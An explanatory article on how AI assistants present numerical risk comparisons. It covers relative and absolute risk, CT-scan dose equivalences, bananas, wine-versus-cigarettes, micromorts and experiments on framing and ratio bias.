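# How AI assistants should compare risks in numbers without misleading people

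## What a risk comparison is and what makes one misleading

A risk comparison relates the size of one risk to something else, called the comparator, so that readers can judge it. The comparator might be the risk from smoking, the level of natural background radiation, or the average person's risk. Doctors, regulators and journalists have long made such comparisons because a figure like 0.1% means little to most people on its own. AI assistants, the chatbots that run on large language models, now make them too.

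Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a tablet that prevents strokes is worth taking. The assistant could answer that the tablet halves the risk of a stroke, or that 998 of every 1,000 people who take it for five years would have had no stroke anyway. Both answers are true of this invented drug, but the person will probably want the tablet after hearing the first and may well decide against it after hearing the second.

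### The basic measures

A hazard is anything that can do harm, and risk is how likely the harm is. Bleach is the same hazard on the kitchen floor as in a locked cupboard, but the risk to a toddler is higher when it's on the floor. Everyday usage is looser. Skubisz, Reimer and Hoffrage, in *Communicating Quantitative Risk Information*, observe that people use "risk" for the bad outcome itself, for its probability, and for the probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. Numerical comparisons mostly concern the probability. The exact term for this is absolute risk, which is the chance that an outcome happens to a stated group in a stated period, so a percentage given without the group and the period is not an absolute risk.

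Within five years, 2 in 1,000 people who do not take the invented tablet have a stroke, compared with 1 in 1,000 people who take it. The first figure is the baseline risk, meaning the absolute risk without the treatment or exposure. The usual measures can all be calculated from these two figures.

| Measure | How to work it out | The tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | risk with the tablet ÷ risk without it | 0.5 |
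| Relative risk reduction | 1 − relative risk | 50% |
| Absolute risk difference | risk with the tablet − risk without it | −1 in 1,000 (0.1 percentage points lower) |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ size of the absolute risk difference | 1,000 people for five years, to spare one a stroke |

The same measures apply to harms. If the tablet also raises the five-year risk of a stomach bleed from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the relative risk is 2 and the difference is 1 in 1,000. The number needed to harm, which is the number of people who take the tablet for each extra bleed, is 1,000.

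The absolute reduction equals the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction, so a relative figure alone doesn't show the size of the benefit. If the baseline risk is 200 in 1,000, the tablet's 50% reduction spares 100 people in every 1,000. Different relative reductions can also produce the same absolute benefit. Skubisz and colleagues work through figures for breast cancer screening in which deaths over ten years fall from 4 in 1,000 women to 3 in 1,000. That relative reduction of 25% is half the tablet's, but the absolute benefit is 1 in 1,000, the same as in the tablet's original example. They point out that the relative and absolute forms are both mathematically correct but suggest different amounts of benefit. In several experiments they review, people favoured a treatment more when they saw the relative form. If a writer gives the two underlying risks, readers can work out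 either form.

To interpret a risk figure, readers need to know its reference class, the group of people or events it applies to, and writers often leave this out. Skubisz and colleagues give the example of a warning that "you are 400% more likely to get into a car accident" while on the phone. The warning leaves out the comparison, which is presumably with the same driver over the same driving time without a phone. Read literally, 400% more likely also means five times as likely, though people often write it when they mean four times. Their other example is the claim that smoking accounts for 30% of cancer deaths, for which they list five possible readings, including that 30% of smokers will die of cancer. Weather forecasts have the same problem. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five countries what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant, about two-thirds of the Americans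 gave the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 3 in 10 days with conditions like these. Between a third and a fifth did so in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Greece, where the most common answers were that it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

Natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single sample, are one way to keep the reference class in view, because each number is visibly part of another. For example, of 2,000 patients, half of whom take the tablet, 3 have a stroke: 2 of the 1,000 who do not take it and 1 of the 1,000 who do. Natural frequencies help only a little with a sum this simple, but much more with test results. Skubisz and colleagues describe an HIV test that detects 99.9% of infections and gives a false alarm in only 0.01% of uninfected people, used on men of whom 0.01% are infected. A man who tests positive has about an even chance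 of being infected, though he would naturally conclude that he almost certainly is. In a group of 10,000 such men, one has the virus and tests positive, and about one of the other 9,999 also tests positive.

### Five kinds of comparison

Risk comparisons differ in how many assumptions they require beyond accurate numbers. The kind that requires the fewest restates the same risk in another form, such as 0.1%, 1 in 1,000, or "rare". Converting between the two numerical forms takes only arithmetic. Words are less dependable because people interpret "rarely" or "frequently" differently depending on the context, so readers need to know what number the word stands for.

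A comparison of risk with and without a treatment or exposure, like the one for the tablet, must use the same outcome, period and reference class for both risks. The treatment or exposure must also have caused the difference in risk. If the people who took the tablet were healthier to begin with, that could explain why their risk was half as high, and the tablet may have done nothing.

Some comparisons also set a person's risk against an average. Telling someone that their chance of a certain cancer is 30% above average gives them a relative risk of 1.3 without the baseline. The result also depends on which group the average covers. A 70-year-old man has a higher risk of most diseases than the average adult, but his risk may be well below the average for men his age.

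A dose comparison equates one exposure with some amount of another, as when a radiographer tells a patient that an X-ray gives the same dose as a certain number of days of natural background radiation. It doesn't give the chance of harm. Estimating that chance requires a model of how harm rises with exposure, and the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

The most demanding kind of comparison is between unrelated hazards. Skubisz and colleagues offer an anthrax example as a model of good practice. In a normal year, the chance that a given person in the United States contracts anthrax is about 1 in 300 million. In 2001, when someone deliberately released spores, it was about 23 in 300 million. Readers can see that the risk rose by a factor of 23 but stayed very small "compared to fatal car accidents for instance". This comparison is reasonable for the country as a whole, but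 it would have falsely reassured people who worked in a building where the spores were, because the whole population was the wrong reference class for them. Even for everyone else, accepting a larger risk on the road does not show that they should dismiss a smaller one from anthrax in the post, because they benefit from driving and get nothing from exposure to anthrax.

### What counts as misleading

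A risk comparison misleads when it leaves a typical reader with a false belief about the size of a risk, or with a judgement that the facts do not support. For example, a patient who hears that a drug "doubles" a rare risk may think the risk is common. A patient who knows exactly how small the risk of a scan is can still reason badly by agreeing to the scan because driving to the hospital was more dangerous, since the danger of the drive has no bearing on whether the scan will help.

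Under this definition, the writer's intentions don't matter, and a comparison can mislead even when every number is correct. Whether it misleads depends on readers, so somebody eventually has to test it with them. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, judge the message instead, calling reporting biased when it is incomplete and one-sided or uses formats that people can't easily follow. This is easier to check and catches many misleading comparisons. They describe mismatched framing, for example, which gives a treatment's benefits in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms. This can make the invented tablet's benefit look much larger than its harm. The statement "it halves your risk of a stroke, and causes a stomach bleed in only 1 person in 1,000" is correct, but the tablet prevents one stroke for each bleed it causes. With the framing reversed, the same tablet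 doubles the risk of bleeding to prevent a stroke in 1 person in 1,000. Checking only the message can miss cases, though. The patient who accepted the scan because of the drive might have had complete and clear figures for both.

A case from Bodemer and Gaissmaier has several of these faults. The press release for a large European trial of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, announced that "screening for prostate cancer can reduce deaths by 20%". For every 1,410 men regularly screened, one fewer died of prostate cancer, which means about 4 such deaths instead of 5. Of those 1,410 men, 48 had unnecessary treatment, which can cause incontinence and impotence. Overall mortality did not change. The release specified deaths from prostate cancer only in the sentence after the 20% claim. Anyone who repeated that claim alone could easily have given the impression that screened men were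 a fifth less likely to die from any cause.

Public health campaigns often aim to persuade rather than inform, and their organisers judge them by how many people turn up for screening or stop smoking. Bodemer and Gaissmaier describe the assumption behind this as the view that most people have little motivation or ability to weigh such decisions for themselves. They argue instead that people can decide if they have the facts, and that the right decision depends on what each person cares about. They cite evidence that patients will accept a higher risk of severe side effects than their physicians would. Informing people seems the better standard for an assistant, at least when someone has asked a question in order to make up their own mind, because a comparison designed to persuade replaces the reader's trade-off with the writer's. Persuasion doesn't always mislead, though. A photograph of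 a smoker's lung is meant to persuade, and many of the people it frightens end up with a sound view of smoking.

A risk comparison can be unfaithful to its sources, inappropriate for its reader, or both. It is faithful if it matches its sources in number, unit, period, outcome and group. It is appropriate if it suits the reader's question and informs their decision without pushing them toward a choice. An assistant might explain the tablet's benefits and harms in clear absolute terms but write "each year" for figures that cover the trial's five years. That comparison is appropriate but unfaithful, because it makes the risk look about five times too large.

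Bodemer and Gaissmaier imagine the reverse case, in which a woman knows that 15 in 100,000 women like her will get cervical cancer and might sensibly decide to skip the smear test. A health official in Germany, where smear tests prevent 10,400 cases a year, might just as sensibly decide to pay for a national programme. An assistant that gave the woman the 10,400 figure would be reporting its source correctly. But the figure is large mainly because Germany has a large population, and it would push her quite hard towards the test while giving her almost no help with her own decision.

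### Why assistants matter

None of these faults is new. Of 222 articles in leading medical journals that Bodemer and Gaissmaier mention, 150 left the underlying absolute risk out of the abstract. Of 202 German websites and newspaper reports on the HPV vaccine against cervical cancer, only 14 gave a correct estimate of how much the vaccine reduces risk. An assistant that paraphrases such material will tend to repeat its omissions. An editor can correct a leaflet once for all its readers, but an assistant writes each comparison on demand for one person, in words that may change with the phrasing of the question, and no editor sees it before that person does.

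More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's July announcement of a feature that lets US users connect their medical records. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the figure at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million a week. Both figures are the company's counts of its own traffic. The growth between them is only approximate, because "healthcare" in January may not cover quite the same messages as "health-related questions" in July.

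Independent surveys in the United States also find heavy use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. Of all adults, 22% use them to get information about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Chatbot use in general is growing too. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew polling which found that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot at some time, up from 33% in 2024.

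Many of the questions invite a risk comparison. In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 46% of the people who had used AI for health in the previous month had used it to understand a medication's side effects. The questions also seem to extend beyond medicine to drugs and alcohol, judging by Euronews' *One in three young adults use AI chatbots for drug and alcohol* (2026).

Only 5% of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful, but someone misled by a comparison has no particular reason to notice. A doctor might notice, but KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that many people, particularly younger ones, turn to AI because health care is expensive or hard to access, and some of them may have no doctor to ask.

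## The arithmetic and assumptions behind dose and risk equivalences

An equivalence is a risk comparison of the form "A equals so much of B", such as "this scan equals three years of natural radiation". Writers calculate it by dividing one quantity by the other. The division is easy, but it's harder to make sure that both quantities measure the same thing and that readers don't take "equals" to mean more than it does.

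### One CT scan, four statements

A CT scan combines many X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body. Suppose a scan gives a patient an effective dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv). Effective dose is a radiation dose weighted for the sensitivity of the organs that receive it and averaged over a population, so a chest scan and a head scan can be compared on the same scale. A radiographer or a chatbot could describe this scan in at least four ways.

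| Statement | Sum | Inputs besides the dose |
|---|---|---|
| It equals 3.3 years of natural background radiation | 10 ÷ 3 | background of 3 mSv a year |
| It equals 100 chest X-rays | 10 ÷ 0.1 | 0.1 mSv per chest X-ray |
| It adds about 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 patients | 0.01 sieverts × 5% | 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert |
| It raises the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from 20% to 20.05% | 20% + 0.05% | the same 5%, and a baseline risk of 20% |

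The cancer figures match those in *What are the Radiation Risks from CT?*, a page for the public from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA puts the extra chance of a fatal cancer from 10 mSv at about 1 in 2,000, or 5% per sievert. About 400 in every 2,000 Americans die of cancer without the scan, so if all 2,000 had it, the total would be about 401. Using 4% per sievert instead would give 4 extra deaths in 10,000 rather than 5, and a lifetime risk of 20.04% rather than 20.05%, which is too small a difference to matter to a patient.

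The X-ray figure is less reliable. Imaging Technology News (2009), a trade publication, reported Mayo Clinic estimates of 0.1 mSv for a chest X-ray with two views and about 3 mSv a year for natural background. But the FDA lists 0.02 mSv for a single view, which makes the same scan equivalent to 500 chest X-rays. Both figures are defensible, so a writer who wants to alarm people can choose the smaller X-ray dose.

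Background radiation varies from country to country. *Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* includes a table of German procedures that equates an 11 mSv scan of the abdomen and pelvis with 5.2 years of background, which implies only about 2.1 mSv a year. At that rate, the 10 mSv scan equals 4.8 years instead of 3.3, although the patient's dose and risk are the same.

Even the 10 mSv is a round number. The FDA's typical doses range from 2 mSv for a head scan to 16 mSv for a scan of the heart's arteries, and the actual dose could be two or three times larger or smaller than the typical one.

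The four statements are likely to leave different impressions. A hundred chest X-rays sounds excessive, while three years of background radiation sounds harmless because everyone gets it anyway. "Five in 10,000" gives the chance of harm directly, and "20% to 20.05%" makes that same chance look negligible.

The comparison with background radiation is also less reassuring than it sounds. At 3 mSv a year, a person who lives to 80 receives 240 mSv from natural sources, which at 5% per sievert carries a 1.2% chance of fatal cancer. Someone who accepts the estimate of 5 in 10,000 for the scan should accept the same estimate for 3.3 years of background radiation. People who find the comparison comforting probably assume that background radiation is harmless.

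A public health official might prefer to know that a million such scans would cause about 500 deaths. The FDA warns that a small individual risk can become a public concern when many people have scans of uncertain benefit. As with the German smear tests, the total is useful for planning a programme but helps a single patient very little. None of these figures includes another risk that the FDA lists alongside cancer, that the scan shows something harmless and leads to unnecessary, possibly invasive, tests.

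### What the cancer estimate assumes

The FDA converts a dose to a number of deaths using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to zero. Most of the evidence comes from the Life Span Study of atomic bomb survivors in Japan. According to *Effective dose in medicine* (Martin, 2020), the survivors' risk appears to rise in a straight line from somewhere below 100 milligray up to several gray. (For whole-body X-rays, a milligray is about equal to a millisievert.) Radiation protection bodies extend that line down to the doses patients get from scans.

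Nobody has been able to check directly whether the line continues that far. Among 2,000 people, the number of cancer deaths would vary by about 18 either way through chance alone, so one extra death would be undetectable. By an ordinary sample-size calculation, researchers would need about 10 million people who had the scan and 10 million who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 20.05% at the usual 5% significance level. Martin likewise says that a definitive answer would take tens of millions of people with known exposures, with matched controls.

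In favour of the model, the FDA points out that some of the survivors received only 5 to 20 mSv, not much more than a scan delivers, and that they had a small increase in cancer deaths. Some scientists believe that low doses don't cause cancer at all, which the FDA calls a minority view. According to Imaging Technology News, the Mayo Clinic's position was that scientists had not proven that the low doses used in medicine increase cancer risk. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because a study too small to detect the predicted effect would fail to prove it even if the model is right.

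The dispute affects some of the four statements more than others. If doses below 10 mSv turn out to be harmless, the 5 deaths in 10,000 become zero, but the scan still equals 3.3 years of background radiation because that figure is just one dose divided by another. A reader who sees the estimate of deaths but isn't told about the model could easily think someone had counted the deaths. Martin similarly complains that published totals of future cancers from medical imaging take little account of the uncertainties or of patients' shorter life expectancy.

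The speed of exposure matters too. A scan delivers its dose in seconds, whereas background radiation takes more than three years to deliver the same amount. Laboratory experiments have tended to show less harm when a dose is spread out. To allow for this, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which developed effective dose, halves the risk it derives from the bomb survivors. Other assessments divide by 1.5, which makes their estimates a third higher than halving would. Effective dose does not reflect speed, so saying that a scan "equals 3.3 years" of background radiation leaves out this difference.

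Effective dose does not account for a patient's age or sex, because it describes a reference person averaged over both sexes and all ages. For CT scans of the trunk, *Dose quantities for measurement and comparison of doses to individual patients* puts the risk of cancer per sievert between 6 and 11 times higher for a 15-year-old girl than for a 65-year-old man. This affects the comparison with background radiation less, since the girl is also more sensitive to background. But an assistant that gave both patients the figure of 5 in 10,000 would be wrong about at least one of them, and probably both.

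Martin says the true risk might be three times higher or lower than the estimate, even for the reference person. For the FDA's figure, that means a range of roughly 2 to 15 deaths in 10,000. He recommends reporting doses above 1 mSv to no more than two significant figures. When a procedure exposes only one organ, as in mammography, he recommends reporting the dose to that organ. *Areas of research to support the system of radiological protection* suggests a separate quantity for males and females of different ages.

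Dose comparisons still have uses. The ICRP accepts effective dose for comparing different diagnostic examinations, and for comparing different technologies for the same examination if the patients are similar in age and sex. Martin thinks comparisons with background radiation or a flight sometimes help patients, particularly those who know little about radiation and have an unrealistic fear of it.

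### Bananas, cigarettes, micromorts and diet drinks

Bananas contain potassium, a small fraction of which is naturally radioactive, and people often use them to explain tiny doses. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Natural Radioactivity in Food* gives the dose from one banana as 0.1 microsieverts, or a ten-thousandth of a millisievert. At that dose, 100 bananas equal a day of natural radiation in the United States, and the CT scan equals 100,000 bananas.

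The usual derivation starts with the roughly half a gram of potassium in a banana, in which about 15 atoms decay every second. Multiplying 15 by a standard factor of about 5 nanosieverts gives a little under 0.08 microsieverts, which people round up to 0.1. But that factor applies to someone who swallows pure radioactive potassium, which stays in the body for weeks. Someone who eats a banana also takes in ordinary potassium, and the kidneys remove a matching amount within hours. The body keeps its potassium constant, so the dose from it is "considered unaffected by diet", according to *Natural Radioactive Materials in the Body and Foods* (2013) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The EPA page doesn't mention this. A banana may still help people picture how small 0.1 microsieverts is, but eating 100 bananas does not add a day's worth of radiation.

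Hydes, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of gender-linked population cancer risks between alcohol and tobacco*, asked how many cigarettes carry the same cancer risk as a bottle of wine. They took the lifetime risk of each cancer in the British population and subtracted the shares due to alcohol and tobacco to get the baseline risk for people who neither drink nor smoke. They then multiplied that baseline by the relative increase from drinking a bottle a week or smoking ten cigarettes a week.

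| Lifetime increase in cancer risk, in percentage points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One bottle of wine a week | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten cigarettes a week | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Cigarettes a week with the same increase as one bottle | about 5 | about 10 |

So for men a weekly bottle equals 1.0 ÷ 2.1 × 10 cigarettes, or about five. Most of the difference between the sexes comes from breast cancer, which accounts for 55% of the extra cases in women who drink a bottle a week.

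Readers can't scale this equivalence up by multiplying. Hydes and colleagues calculate that three bottles a week equal 8 cigarettes for men and 23 for women, rather than 15 and 30, because neither risk rises in proportion to consumption. They also had to extrapolate the risk of smoking ten cigarettes a week, because studies rarely report on people who smoke fewer than about 35. They gave no confidence intervals because they thought these would suggest too much precision. When they halved several of the inputs as a check, the equivalent for one bottle fell to four cigarettes for men and stayed at ten for women.

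The larger difficulty is that the word "cigarette" suggests more harm than the equivalence measures. The equivalence covers only new cases of cancer, while many people who hear "cigarettes" will also think of heart and lung disease. Counting cases also leaves out differences in survival between cancers. About 78% of women with breast cancer survive for ten years, compared with 5% of people with lung cancer. The reputation of cigarettes makes the comparison memorable, and Hydes and colleagues say that their measure exploits the success of past messages about smoking. They also say outright that moderate drinking is not equivalent to smoking, and the Science Media Centre's *cancer risk smoking/alcohol* (2019), a briefing on the study for journalists, repeats the point.

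A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The unit lets people compare different hazards, provided that they state the period or activity each figure covers. Among the insured members of one American divers' association, scuba diving carried 164 micromorts a year, or 5 per dive. Both figures are correct. Skydiving carries about 8 micromorts per jump, so a writer can make diving look more dangerous than skydiving by quoting the yearly figure, or less dangerous by quoting the figure per dive.

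The choice of unit can almost remove a large gap between two travel risks. On recent British figures for collisions, a person reaches one micromort by walking 30 miles or driving 370, so walking looks about 12 times as dangerous per mile. But walking 30 miles at 3 miles an hour takes 10 hours, and driving 370 miles at 30 miles an hour takes a little over 12, so the risks per hour are nearly the same. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) criticised official reports for failing to compare like with like, and calculated deaths in England per million hours of travel, which is the same as micromorts per hour. For men, the rates for walking, cycling and driving were all between 0.15 and 0.45. Distance is the better unit for someone who has to reach a particular place, and time seems better for someone deciding how to spend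 a free afternoon.

By the same arithmetic, the CT scan carries 500 micromorts, equal to about 60 parachute jumps, but this comparison should rarely be used. The jump figure comes from a count of 413 deaths in 48.6 million American jumps, while the scan figure comes from a disputed model. A failed parachute also kills at once, whereas a cancer from a scan might appear decades later and shorten the patient's life by far fewer years. Statisticians have a separate unit for slow risks of this kind, the microlife, which is half an hour of life expectancy.

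Cans of diet drink differ from the other examples because the comparator isn't a risk. An acceptable daily intake is the amount of an additive that regulators judge a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They usually find the highest dose that did no observed harm to animals and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. If a sweetener's daily limit is 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and a can contains 200 milligrams, a 70-kilogram adult reaches the limit at 14 cans a day and a 20-kilogram child at 4.

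The calculation shows how far someone's intake is from the limit, but not how likely harm is above or below it. Seven cans are half the adult's limit, but they don't carry half of any particular risk, and a fifteenth can doesn't make the drink dangerous. A different safety factor would give a different number of cans for the same drink. So 14 cans a day is the correct limit for this adult, but it is a misreading to say "You would need 14 cans a day to be at risk."

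### Conditions for a valid equivalence

If "A equals so much of B" describes two risks, five things should match.

| What must match | What to check | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | deaths, cases, or all harm to health | wine and cigarettes, where only cancer cases are equal |
| Period | a day, a year or a lifetime on both sides | a diver's risk over a year against the risk of one jump |
| Unit of exposure | per mile, hour, trip or dose | walking and driving, which are far apart per mile but nearly equal per hour |
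| Group | age, sex, and whether everyone counts or only those exposed | one figure for a girl of 15 and a man of 65 |
| Strength of evidence | counted deaths or a model's estimate | parachute jumps and CT scans |

Many of these faults appeared together in a chart that the National Research Council criticised in its 1989 book on risk communication. The chart is a risk ladder, a list of hazards in order of size, and it ranks smoking, motorcycling, diagnostic X-rays, lightning and a daily diet soda by annual deaths per million people. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, the chapter that discusses the chart, lists five weaknesses. For instance, the chart gives no uncertainties, doesn't define the periods of exposure, and leaves unclear whether the million are the whole population or only the people exposed. That last omission can change the figure greatly. If 1 person in 100 rides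 a motorcycle, motorcycling deaths per million riders are 100 times motorcycling deaths per million people.

According to the chapter, a second ladder is better. It compares levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, with smoking and other causes of lung cancer. All the risks on it involve the same disease over a lifetime or a working life. But it leaves out how much time people spend indoors, and nobody knew whether readers had an accurate idea of the risks from smoking or X-rays.

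Applied strictly, the conditions would rule out nearly every comparison between unrelated hazards. The National Academies recommend comparing the same hazard at different times, or different ways of achieving the same purpose, wherever possible. For example, a writer could compare the CT scan with an ultrasound that might answer the same medical question. Where no close match exists, a writer can still make a fair comparison by stating how the two risks differ. Adding "in cancer cases alone, and for women" to the wine equivalence is clumsy, but without it most readers will probably assume that the equivalence also covers other harms and applies to men.

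Multiplying an equivalence is valid only if both sides rise in proportion, so it doesn't work for hundreds of bananas or cases of wine. A safety limit also can't be used as a measure of risk, even if the units match.

### Whether a comparison argues for acceptance

Even a comparison that meets all of these conditions can draw a serious objection. Suppose a company's new plant will expose its neighbours to a risk of 10 deaths a year per million people, and a spokesman points out that driving kills about 240 per million. The neighbours choose to drive and benefit from it, but the company chose the plant for them and perhaps keeps most of the benefit. Many of them will hear the comparison as an argument that they have no right to complain.

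The National Academies use these same figures for driving and an unnamed hazard, and reject the argument as faulty. Their counterexample, which doesn't depend on who imposed the risk, is that house fires kill about a tenth as many people as driving does, but a homeowner should still take reasonable care with a gas stove. Whether a risk is worth accepting depends on what people get in return and how easily they could avoid it. Small risks also add up. Together, 24 such plants would be as deadly as driving, though the spokesman could defend each of them in the same way.

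People also care about more than the probability. The chapter describes research on two qualities that affect their reactions, which psychologists call "dread" (uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal) and "unknown" (unfamiliar, unobserved, slow to show its effects). To many people, equating the risk of a year near a nuclear power plant with that of an extra 3 miles by car ignores what makes the two different. It is worth testing how readers respond to such comparisons, as researchers did in a survey about the Fukushima nuclear accident.

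The usual defence of risk comparisons is that they need only convey size. The National Academies chapter agrees that they help people grasp unfamiliar magnitudes, while insisting that they can't establish whether a risk is acceptable. This seems right, but a writer can easily abuse the defence by comparing a hazard only with larger ones, which makes it look trivial without calling it acceptable. The chapter therefore advises comparing a risk with others that clearly relate to it. It also favours using several comparisons, partly because people may badly misjudge any one comparison risk, however familiar.

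Some people do use everyday risks to decide what is acceptable. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a 2026 paper on research ethics, discusses how much risk is permissible in studies that deliberately infect volunteers. It describes a "1 percent standard" that David Resnik derived by comparing the risks society permits in medical procedures, activities and occupations, though it calls the derivation rather opaque. The analogy with the plant is weak, however, because an ethics committee uses such a threshold to decide what volunteers may agree to, and each volunteer can still refuse.

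An assistant answering a question about a scan is in a simpler position, because the patient has usually asked how large the risk is and will make the decision. The assistant can answer part of that question by saying that the dose is about the same as three years of natural background radiation. If it adds that there is therefore no reason to worry, it is making a judgement about the patient's own trade-off that doesn't follow from the dose comparison.

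## Experiments on how the same risk is expressed

In the standard experiment on risk wording, researchers describe the same risk to different groups in different ways. One group might read that a drug gives "1 in 50" people a rash, and another that it gives "2%" of people a rash. If the researchers assign the versions at random and the groups judge the drug differently, the wording is the likely cause.

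Researchers mostly measure objective understanding (whether people can correctly answer a question about the risk's size), perceived risk (how large it seems to them), and what people say they would do. A format can change one of these a lot and barely change another. Because studies use different rating scales, reviewers often convert differences into standard deviations (SD). By a common convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

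### Relative and absolute figures

In the Cochrane review *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions*, Akl and colleagues (2011) used 35 studies of health professionals and consumers to compare relative and absolute risk reductions. People found a relative reduction 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than the equivalent absolute reduction, and they perceived the benefit as 0.41 standard deviations larger. Professionals and consumers responded similarly.

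The evidence on understanding is less clear. Akl and colleagues found almost no difference between the two forms (0.02 SD), but the confidence interval (−0.39 to 0.43) is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for writers of patient decision aids, concludes that relative figures reduce understanding. The largest recent effort to settle such questions is Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of systematic reviews of experiments on health numbers. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that relative differences have more effect on intentions and on how effective a treatment seems, while people calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities.

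In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, 68% of 132 primary care doctors said they would take medication to reduce their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% of another 136 said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. But the second version also gave the baseline and described the outcome as staying well instead of dying, so the 50-point gap can't be attributed to the relative form alone.

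Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding either. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (2024) described patients with gum disease, 4 in 100 of whom would lose several teeth if untreated. A treatment that prevented 25% of those losses would spare 1 patient in 100, but many dentists who read the percentage thought it would spare 25. Dentists given absolute numbers did slightly better, but most in both groups were wrong, typically because they ignored the 4 in 100. Readers given only the relative figure, as in a 1995 British warning about contraceptive pills, have no baseline from which to work out the absolute change.

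### Denominators and "1 in X"

In an experiment by Yamagishi, people judged cancer riskier when told it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice the first. Psychologists call this ratio bias. Readers respond to the numerator, here the number of deaths, and give too little weight to the denominator.

Price and Matthews (2009) describe that experiment in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*. They suspected that readers follow whichever number stands out. In the largest of their own four experiments, 88 students imagined that they and other people had eaten contaminated food or drunk contaminated water. Everyone read the chance of falling ill, which was 10% or 30%. One group also read how many people were exposed, from 10 to 1,000, and felt safer as that number grew. Another group read that "several" people were exposed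 and how many of them experts expected to fall ill. These students felt less safe as the expected number of cases grew, even though the stated percentage stayed the same. Among students who read both numbers, the number of people exposed didn't affect how safe they felt.

Giving both numbers may help, but it doesn't always prevent the bias. Yamagishi's participants had both and still showed it, although the questionnaire stated the denominator only once, at the start. Price and Matthews also describe an Australian experiment in which most people rated causes of death as riskier when they read deaths per year than when they read deaths per day (36,500 against 100 for cancer). Rewording the sentence to emphasise one number or the other had no effect. The students in Price and Matthews's experiments gave a "gut feeling" on a scale without numbers, which the researchers chose because a numerical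 scale prompts people to calculate. The bias may therefore be weaker in people who calculate.

A time period works like a denominator. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that driving without a seatbelt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury per trip, and others that it carries a 33% chance over 50 years. The two figures agree if the driver makes about 40,000 trips, but the lifetime figure made people more cautious. The lifetime figure is arguably better here, since few people decide about seatbelts one trip at a time.

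In 2011, Pighin and colleagues reported that a medical risk seems greater and more worrying in the form "1 in X", so that "1 in 12" seems worse than "10 in 120". This may be because readers can easily imagine being the one. The effect is the opposite of ratio bias, in which a larger numerator makes a risk seem greater. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues ran five replications, reported in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), and three of them found no significant effect. Pooling these with the original experiments gave an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than Pighin and colleagues had estimated but not negligible. People with poor number skills were no more susceptible than anyone else.

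Most of these experiments collected ratings, but Pighin and colleagues (2023) used real money. In four online studies, 1,039 people received £1 and chose between losing part of it for certain and taking a chance of losing it all. Fewer people gambled when the chance of losing was written as "1 in X". This held when the two options were worth the same on average and when the gamble was somewhat better, but the effect disappeared when the gamble was much better. If the same is true in medicine, using "1 in X" would mainly affect close decisions.

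The direction of the effect may also depend on the size of the risk. In *From numerical to empathy* (2025), the form raised people's estimates of small chances by about 13 points and lowered their estimates of large ones by about 14. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1 to 26.

The stronger objection to "1 in X" is that it makes risks hard to compare. A reader has to notice that 1 in 40 is a bigger risk than 1 in 60, and working out the difference is harder still. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, a Making Numbers Meaningful review by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000.

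### Survival, death and words

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. One group of 247 people read the results as survival figures. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiotherapy, all 100 survived the treatment, 77 were alive after one year and 22 after five. In this group, 18% chose radiotherapy. Another 336 people read the same results as deaths, such as 10 deaths from surgery and none from radiotherapy, and 44% chose radiotherapy. The wording affected doctors as much as patients. People seem to give more weight to avoiding a 10% chance of dying than to raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

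Framing effects have held up fairly well. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found moderate to strong evidence for only six conclusions about single probabilities, one of which is that framing strongly affects risky choices. A writer can avoid choosing a frame by giving both counts, as in "90 survive and 10 die".

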